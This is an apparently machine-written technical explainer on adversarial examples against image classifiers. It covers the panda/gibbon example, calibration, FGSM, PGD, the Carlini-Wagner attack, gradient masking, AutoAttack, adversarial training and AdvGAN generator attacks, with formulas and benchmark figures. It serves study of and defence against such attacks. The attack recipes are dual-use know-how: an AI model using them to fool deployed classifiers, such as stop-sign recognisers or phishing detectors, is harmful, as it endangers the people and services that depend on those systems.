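# Adversarial examples against image classifiers: gradient attacks, generative attacks and confident errors

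## What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning system gets wrong although a person can easily see what it is. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and in 2004 other researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to create them for neural networks, and one of the groups coined the term.

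The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved each colour value up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change to each value is about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, it alters only the 32-bit numbers that the network receives, not the 8-bit picture. The pattern of changes does not resemble a gibbon either, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when given the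 pattern on its own.

### From pixels to a confidence

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, reaches the classifier as a list of 150,528 numbers. Layer after layer of arithmetic turns that list into one score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

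Suppose there are three classes, panda, gibbon and sloth, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability, here 67%. If the panda's logit rises from 2 to 7, the confidence rises to 99.7%. An attacker who can shift one logit by a few units can therefore turn an uncertain answer into a near-certain one. The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so this kind of classifier can't answer "none of these" and assigns a label even to television static.

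The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with 67% confidence are right two times in three. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 predictions it makes at 90% confidence are correct. If only 70 are, it is overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as P(label correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. It measures how far a classifier falls short with the expected calibration error. To compute this, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With 100 predictions at 90%, of which 70 are correct, and 300 predictions at 60%, of which 180 are correct, the gaps are 0.20 and 0 and the error is 0.05. The modern networks that Guo and colleagues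 tested were often overconfident, especially the deeper and wider ones.

Calibration describes an average over a particular set of images. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on ordinary test photographs and still be wrong at 99% confidence on every image an attacker sends, because the attacker selects images the classifier gets wrong or makes images that would never appear among ordinary photographs. Even without an attacker, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found higher calibration error for all models when the test images differed in kind from the training images, even after correcting for each model's general over- or underconfidence.

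### The oracle and the definitions

To call a classifier wrong, one needs the right answer from somewhere. Formal work takes it from an oracle, a function o that returns the true label of an image and stands for human judgement. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define it only on images that look legitimate to people. Writing f for the classifier, they call x an unrestricted adversarial example if the oracle can label it and

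f(x) ≠ o(x).

That is the whole condition. Television static fails it, however high the classifier's confidence, since static has no true label to miss.

A bounded adversarial example needs a starting point as well, an image x′ from a labelled test set, and Song and colleagues ask for

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

This means that x lies within distance ε of x′, the classifier gets x′ right, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets x wrong. The double bars stand for a distance, and attackers commonly use one of three. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of all the changes together, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of values changed. A change can be small by one distance and large by another. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 lets the attacker alter every colour value by up to four of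 the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. On a 224 by 224 photograph, such a change has an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, about the same as the 6.0 produced by turning a dozen black pixels white.

A natural adversarial example is a real, unaltered image for which f(x) ≠ o(x). Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced the term in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) and collected 7,500 such photographs under the name ImageNet-A. The photographs are not typical of their classes. For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 pictures and discarded every one that either of two fixed classifiers labelled correctly or gave more than a 15% probability of being a dragonfly. That left 8,925. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, which reduced these to 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures from those by hand. They estimate that people label about 90% of the collection correctly.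 Classifiers can be wildly wrong on these images, labelling different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Whether a misclassified natural photograph also counts as a bounded example depends on the definition. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating images that resemble natural errors, requires only that x lie within ε of some natural image and that f(x) ≠ o(x). A misclassified photograph qualifies because it lies at distance zero from itself, so the natural examples are a subset of the bounded ones, which are a subset of the unrestricted ones. Song and colleagues also require the classifier to get the starting image right. Under their definition, a misclassified photograph can't serve as its own starting point, so it is a bounded example only in the very unlikely case that another, correctly classified test image lies within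 ε of it. The choice of definition affects what a success rate means. If a classifier already misclassifies 20% of unmodified test photographs, an attack on it has a 20% success rate under the looser definition before it changes any pixels.

The looser definition also includes a different kind of failure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten 3 that looks like a 5 to people after 20 pixels are changed, but that some classifiers still label 3. They call this an invariance adversarial example. Collins and colleagues would have to count it for a large enough ε, because the classifier errs on an image close to a real one. Song and colleagues would not count it as a bounded adversarial example, because people no longer give both images the same label.

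### What the distance bound is for

The broad definition is hard to work with because it requires consulting the oracle about every image, and asking people is slow and expensive. With the bounded definition, nobody has to check the new picture. If a test photograph is labelled "panda" and no colour value has changed by more than 4/255, the new picture also shows a panda. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this is how the bounded definition became customary.

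Goodfellow and colleagues gave an argument for very small bounds that does not depend on human vision. An 8-bit image discards all information below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently when they differ by less than that. Even a bound of 4/255 is too large for this argument and rests instead on the observation that people see the same thing in both images.

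Larger bounds can allow changes that alter what people see in an image. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such changes in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where earlier work had allowed changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that bound, their automated method made people read a different digit on 37% of images, and editing by hand did so on 88%. At 0.3 the figures were 21% and 26%. One of the classifiers they examined had a mathematical guarantee that no change within 0.4 could alter its correct answer on 87% of test digits. Its answers matched people's on 12% of the hand-edited images. The guarantee was sound, but it applied to the original label even when an edit had made people read a different digit.

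A better measure of distance would help. An ideal one would always place images of the same class nearer to each other than to images of another class, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building it is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label any new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The same problem occurs with photographs as well as digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a classifier that set a record for resisting bounded attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. When the researchers showed people the attacked images that the classifier still got wrong, people got many of them wrong too. Some of the errors that the benchmark counts against the classifier are therefore not errors under either definition, because the images no longer clearly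 show what they are labelled as.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within a bound. In an example from Song and colleagues, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put up a new sign with a different font and size. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

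Without the bound, an image can no longer take its label from an original, so something else has to establish what it shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which that decision is left entirely to people. Attackers may submit any picture, but it counts only if every human judge agrees that it unambiguously shows a bird, or unambiguously a bicycle, and the classifier gives the other label instead of abstaining. To stop a classifier from winning by abstaining, the rules require 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary pictures. Song and colleagues instead start from a generative model that produces images of a requested class. They use that class as a presumptive label, which people then check.

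### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim classifier, the one the attack is meant to fool. This includes its gradients, which show how fast the classifier's error grows as each colour value in an image changes. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial system, but researchers study the white-box case because, according to NIST, it tests a system against worst-case adversaries. A black-box attacker can only send images and read the classifier's answers, which may include confidences or only labels. Recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

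An attacker can also use transfer, by taking or training a surrogate classifier, running a white-box attack on it, and sending the resulting images to the victim classifier. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues recount, earlier work found that classifiers with different designs, or trained on different portions of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. In the panda example, the method pushed the picture away from "panda", and the classifier happened to answer "gibbon". A targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance. With 1,000 classes, it has only one acceptable outcome, while an untargeted attack has 999, some of which are easy mistakes between similar classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes for ImageNet-A, they avoided pairs such as the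 Norwich and the Norfolk terrier, because confusing those reveals much less about a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.

### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks with opposed training goals. The word "adversarial" in its name refers to this opposition, not to adversarial examples. The generator turns a latent vector, which is a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator scores images and learns to separate real ones from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. Song and colleagues use a variant whose generator also takes a class label. An auxiliary classifier learns to recognise the classes, and the generator learns to produce images that this classifier assigns to the requested class. Given the label 7, the generator produces a different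 7 for each latent vector.

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many steps. Training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise, xₜ = α(t)·x₀ + β(t)·noise, and the share of noise increases with t until the image is unrecognisable. A network learns to estimate the noise from xₜ and t, and subtracting its estimate gives a guess at the original image. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, because jumping straight to the guess usually gives a poorer picture, as Collins and colleagues note. To generate a particular class, one runs the network with and without the class label at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. An attacker can intervene at any step, whereas a GAN's generator turns a latent vector into a finished picture in one pass.

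## Gradient search: from one step to projected gradient descent

A white-box attacker can use the same kind of gradient computation that trained the classifier. Training measures the error on a picture with a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.4 when p is 0.67 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which shows how fast the loss changes with each weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss changes with each colour value in the picture. For a 224 by 224 photograph, one forward and one backward pass give these rates for all 150,528 colour values.

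### The closest picture with a chosen label

The first of these attacks on deep networks looked for the shortest route to a wrong answer. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change r for which the classifier labels x + r as l, with every colour value still between 0 and 1. The label itself gives a search nothing to follow, because it stays constant and then jumps. They therefore replaced it with the loss for label l and minimised

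c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The first term keeps the picture near the original and the second moves it towards label l. If the constant c is too large, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label. If c is too small, the label changes but the picture changes more than necessary. They searched for the value of c that gave the closest picture with label l, solving the problem for each value with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine.

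The attack made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label varied photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps. Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of the attack with random noise on handwritten digits indicates that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. The attack's changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced accuracy to 0%.

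### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would seldom hit. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that the cause is the networks' nearly linear behavior, since even a purely linear classifier has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

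Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a logit z for the wrong class by multiplying each colour value by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. The probability of the wrong class is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so a photograph with a z of −2 has a 12% probability of the wrong class. There are 150,528 weights, all of size 0.002, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 4/255.

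Changing one value by the full amount moves z by only 0.00003. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all the contributions point the same way:

150,528 × 0.002 × 4/255 ≈ 4.7.

The logit rises from −2 to 2.7, and the probability of the wrong class from 12% to 94%. If the attacker instead changes every value by the same 4/255 but chooses the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and that square root is 388. The logit then moves by about 388 × 0.002 × 4/255, or 0.01, and the probability stays at 12%. The two altered photographs are equally far from the original in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance.

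In general, with n inputs, an average weight of size m and a bound of ε, the aligned change moves the logit by εmn. With the same weights and bound, the logit for a 28 by 28 greyscale digit could shift by only 0.02. The shift grows with the number of inputs only if the weights don't shrink in proportion as inputs are added.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25. Deep networks aren't linear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) supports this view with the finding that the logit of the target class rises almost linearly along a straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version. The linear account works less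 well for larger changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that, as the bound grows, successful changes line up less and less with the gradient at the original picture.

### The fast gradient sign method

The linear account leads directly to an attack. Write J(x) for the loss on picture x with its correct label, g for the gradient of J at x, and η for the change. Close to x, the loss is approximately

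J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each term can be maximised separately. If the slope gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g).

The formula ignores the size of each slope, so even a colour value with a gentle slope gets the full change. The ℓ∞ bound allows this because it limits each value's change separately. A targeted attack computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the signed change instead of adding it.

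Goodfellow and colleagues used one gradient per picture to raise a neural network's error rate on MNIST digits to 89.4% at ε = 0.25. Their approximation is exact for the two-class linear classifier but only local for a deep network, so a single large step can overshoot. The remedy is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a bound of 16/255, one step fooled ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, on 49.2% of pictures, while ten steps of 1.6/255 fooled it on 99.6%. However, the one-step pictures fooled other classifiers more often.

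### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues added a random start to the iterated method and made it the standard test. Their version of projected gradient descent, or PGD, runs as follows for a picture with correct label y and a bound ε:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for label y at the current picture.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
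4. Project the picture back into the allowed region: set any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Take a colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the settings they used for CIFAR-10. Suppose the random start puts it at 97 and the slope stays positive. Five steps bring it to 107, the sixth takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the slope changes sign later, because other parts of the picture have changed, the value moves back to 106. The one-step method has no such chance to revise a choice. (The name says "descent" although the loop climbs the loss, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

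Gradient search can stop at a minor peak in the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at distinct pictures, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a classifier trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

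### The smallest sufficient change

PGD gets a fixed allowance and uses as much of it as raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner went back to the earlier question of how little change is enough. For a target label t, the ℓ2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c·max(Z* − Zₜ, −κ),

where δ is the change, Zₜ is the logit of the target class and Z* is the largest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, the second term is positive as long as another class leads and drops to zero once the target draws level. From then on, the search only has the size of the change left to reduce. A larger κ demands a lead. At κ = 5, the full lead makes the target class about 148 times as probable as the runner-up, which is useful to an attacker who wants a confident error.

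Carlini and Wagner write each colour value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so they can search over w without clipping. They also choose c by a form of binary search, because the smallest c that still produces the target label usually gives the picture closest to the original. When comparing loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

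Carlini and Wagner compared the ℓ∞ version of their attack with the one-step and iterated gradient-sign methods on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. When any wrong label would do, all three methods succeeded on every picture with an average bound of 0.004, about one of the 255 steps in a pixel's range. With a randomly chosen target label, the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on every picture, with an average bound of 0.006. The iterated method succeeded on 99% with a bound of 0.01, and the one-step method on 2% with a bound of 0.064. The Carlini–Wagner attack was about ten times slower than the iterated method, but none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per picture.

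Running PGD on a test set gives robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change them within a stated bound. Carlini–Wagner instead gives the distance from each picture to the nearest error found. Both can make a classifier look more robust than it is, because either search can miss errors that exist.

### Training on attacked pictures

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their one-step attack for defence. At each training step, they made new adversarial examples against the current network and trained on these and the original pictures in equal measure. The network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the remaining errors were still confident. Training on random noise of the same size still left the error rate at 86.2% or more, as expected from the linear example.

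The trouble with one-step adversarial training is that a network can learn to recognise the narrow set of pictures that the one-step method produces. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger bounds, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. They restated the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and the average is over labelled pictures (x, y). The inner maximum is an attack, which searches for the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most, while the outer minimum is training, which searches for weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. If the inner maximum were small for every picture, no allowed change could fool the classifier.

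The training program takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each, and updates the weights as if the attacked pictures were ordinary training data. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update needs eight backward passes instead of one. By Danskin's theorem, an update computed at the exact inner maximum also lowers the min-max loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

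For the linear classifier, the inner maximum is reached by a change that moves the logit by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 4.7 in the example above. Adversarial training moves every training picture's logit toward the wrong class by this amount before computing the loss. Training can reduce this shift by shrinking the weights overall, or offset it by separating the classes with a wider margin.

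A deep network needs enough capacity to fit a boundary that stays clear of the whole region around each picture. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every picture the same label. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained the same way correctly labelled 87.3% of unmodified pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same design had reached 95.2% on unmodified pictures. The resistance was also specific to the kind of attack used in training. On MNIST, where training used a bound of 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that bound.

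### Masked gradients

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless, even if many adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, shows how it can happen by accident. It divides a network's logits by a constant, such as 100, during training but not when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits of such a network were on average about 80 times as large as those of an ordinary one.

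If the logits for panda, gibbon and sloth are 2, 1 and 0, multiplying them by 100 keeps the label "panda" but lowers the probability of "gibbon" from 24% to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The probability of "panda" rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit vanishes, because it depends on how far the probability of "panda" is from 1 and the other probabilities are from 0. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on 100% of pictures.

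The problem was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference that were all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven seemed strong only because their gradients were defective. They broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping within each defence's stated bounds. They also distinguish three kinds of defect and give a remedy for each.

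Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful slope. One defence turned each colour value into a row of on-off digits, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to the colour value usually changes none of the digits. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack cut the defence's accuracy from the 50% its designers had measured to 0% without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% with it. That 30% is well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

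Another defence produced stochastic gradients by resizing and padding every picture at random, so a change that worked for one random draw could fail on the next. An attack that averaged the gradient over many draws reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, though the defence's designers had considered such an attack computationally impossible.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a picture through a very long computation. One such defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each digit with the nearest one a GAN can generate, then classifies the replacement. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified digits among the GAN's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual version often altered them, and the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

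Several symptoms can reveal masking without a new attack. A one-step attack may beat an iterated one, or an attacker without access to gradients may beat one who has them. Random guessing within the bound may find errors that a gradient search misses. An attack with an unlimited bound may fall short of 100% success, which it should reach because the attacker could replace the whole picture. Of the nine defences, the two that showed no sign of masking were both forms of adversarial training. The original version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

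### AutoAttack

These symptoms help only if someone looks for them, and defences are often tested by the people who proposed them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each new defence.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best picture so far. One version uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a ratio of logit differences that is immune to the scaling trick. In its basic form, the ratio for a correctly classified picture is

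−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

with the logits in descending order. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 it is −0.5, and for 200, 100 and 0 it is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves a picture across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

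Croce and Hein's results on three CIFAR-10 classifiers show why the mixture matters. One is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other two are defences published in 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues. The figures are percentages of test pictures still classified correctly, at a bound of about 8/255.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
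|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the second classifier, PGD with the usual loss finds almost no adversarial examples, while PGD with the logit ratio fools it on every picture. On the third, FAB fails completely and the gradient-free attack is the strongest, which is one symptom of gradient masking. Across 49 classifiers, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers. These results weaken the conjecture that PGD is about as good as a gradient attack can be. It nearly holds for the adversarially trained network but fails badly where gradients are masked.

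AutoAttack can still miss errors, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. One MNIST classifier in their comparison had a mathematical proof that at least 93.32% of test digits were safe from any change within 0.3. AutoAttack found no errors on 93.96%, so it missed errors on at most 0.64% of the digits.

### Current robust accuracy and its cost

On ImageNet, robust accuracy has more than doubled since Croce and Hein's tests. The one classifier they tested at 4/255, a network from 2019, had 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four classifiers that are more robust, all adversarially trained with three-step PGD. The best is Swin-L, with 197 million weights. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, its accuracy is 79.7% without an attack, 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack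 at 4/255. The small difference between the two attacks gives no sign of serious masking. The weakest of the four, ResNet-101, has 71.0% accuracy without an attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack fails on about 78% of the pictures that Swin-L classifies correctly before the attack. Of the 37.7% of pictures that Swin-L gets wrong under attack, more than half were already wrong before any change. With a sample of 1,000 pictures, the robust accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

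RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 RobustBench entries published up to 2024. The top CIFAR-10 entry reaches 75.3% at 8/255, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Reznik and colleagues consulted the ImageNet ranking in February 2025, so classifiers published since then may score higher than Swin-L.

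The gain comes with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, and papers on robust classifiers seldom report how much lower. Bunzel compared each entry with standard classifiers and found that the 30 robust ImageNet classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unmodified pictures than ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The largest drop was 20.5 points, while one robust classifier was slightly more accurate than its counterpart. On CIFAR-10, the average drop was 7.9 points among classifiers for which Bunzel had a standard figure for exactly the same design. Mądry and colleagues' network had the same drop, from 95.2% to 87.3%.

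The adversarially trained classifiers average 17.9 points below the most accurate standard ImageNet classifier, which reaches 91.0%. That gap overstates the effect of adversarial training because it also includes differences in design and training data. The same-design comparison may understate the effect, because Bunzel used accuracies from an original training recipe for several of the standard networks, even where a newer recipe exists. Using the newer recipe could widen the gap.

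## Generator networks trained to produce the perturbation

PGD and the fast gradient sign method compute a new perturbation for each picture. An attacker with many pictures to alter can instead train a network, called a generator, that takes in a picture and outputs a change to add to it. Training is slow but happens only once. Each later attack takes one forward pass through the generator and needs neither gradients nor the victim classifier. Such a generator edits an existing picture, whereas an ordinary GAN's generator makes a whole picture from a latent vector.

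### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced an attack of this kind called AdvGAN. It trains a generator G and a discriminator D against a victim classifier whose weights stay fixed. The generator turns a picture x into a change G(x), and the altered picture x + G(x) goes to both the discriminator and the classifier. For a targeted attack with label t, the generator's training minimises

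L = L_attack + a·L_realism + b·L_size,

where the constants a and b set the weight of the last two terms. Each term is an average over the training pictures:

- L_attack: loss(x + G(x), t)
- L_realism: log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x)))
- L_size: max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The attack loss is low when the classifier gives the altered picture the label t. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's logit loss for this term.

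In the realism loss, D gives the probability that a picture is unaltered. The discriminator's training raises this loss and the generator's training lowers it. If D gives an altered picture a 10% chance of being unaltered, the second logarithm is −0.1. If the generator finds a change that raises this chance to 90%, the logarithm falls to −2.3. (For more stable training, the experiments used a version with squares instead of logarithms.)

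The size loss is zero until the change reaches length c and then grows with the excess. It penalizes large changes but doesn't cap their size, so Xiao and colleagues also kept all the attacks they compared within a fixed bound, 0.3 for MNIST digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of digits with all three losses and on 91.1% without the discriminator. Replacing the size loss with a plain penalty on length, which also penalises small changes, reduced the success rate to 86.2%. The discriminator's benefit is surprising, because requiring realism should restrict the generator. The benefit may depend on the set-up, since Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, got worse results when they added a discriminator loss to a similar generator.

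AdvGAN also worked on larger pictures: with a bound of 0.01, it made Inception v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label to all 100 ImageNet-style photographs tested. Xiao and colleagues then showed 50 people pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds each and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This is weak evidence of the discriminator's contribution, because changing pixel values by two or three steps out of 255 is hard to see whichever attack does it, and the study included no other attack.

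The main advantage of a trained generator is speed. AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for a Carlini–Wagner-type optimisation attack. These times exclude training the generator.

A generator can also find errors that a gradient search misses. Mądry and colleagues published a robust MNIST classifier as a public challenge. PGD reduced its accuracy to 93.7% and the optimisation attack to 91.7%, while AdvGAN reduced it to 88.9%. AdvGAN was much less effective when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues trained generators against ordinary classifiers and tested the resulting adversarial examples on adversarially trained versions of the same networks. Success rates ranged from 5.6% to 29.5%, still higher than those of the two other attacks in all but one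 comparison.

### The same gradient, used during training

Generator training computes the same gradient as PGD. Instead of using it to change the picture, the training program passes it one stage further back, to the generator's weights θ. Writing x_adv for x + G(x), the chain rule gives

∂L_attack/∂θ = (∂L_attack/∂x_adv) · (∂G(x)/∂θ).

The first factor is the gradient that PGD would follow at x_adv with the same loss. The second describes how each generator weight affects each colour value in the perturbation. A training step adjusts the generator's weights θ and leaves the classifier unchanged.

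A generator uses the same weights for every picture, so an update that improves the attack on one picture can weaken it on another. Suppose a generator can output only one pattern for all pictures. Raising one colour value increases the victim classifier's loss at a rate of 3 in one picture and lowers it at a rate of 1 in another. PGD would raise the value in the first picture and lower it in the second. The average rate is +1, so training the generator raises the value in both and makes the second picture slightly easier to classify. A generator that takes the picture as input can treat the two differently, but only if its weights capture what distinguishes them.

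AdvGAN also has a black-box version, which takes the gradient from a surrogate classifier trained to reproduce the victim's output probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues trained the surrogate on ordinary pictures alone, the attack succeeded on only 10.3% of pictures against a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The surrogate had not been trained to match the victim on altered pictures. They then alternated between updating the generator against the surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the victim's outputs for the newly altered pictures. This raised the success rate to 78.5%. On three MNIST classifiers, it rose from between 31% and 87% to at least 90%.

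### When training pays for itself

One can compare the costs by counting gradient evaluations, each consisting of a forward and a backward pass through the classifier for one picture. PGD with T steps on N pictures needs N × T evaluations. Training a generator on M pictures for E epochs, or full passes through the training set, needs M × E, however many pictures the attacker alters later. The two costs are equal when

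N = M × E / T.

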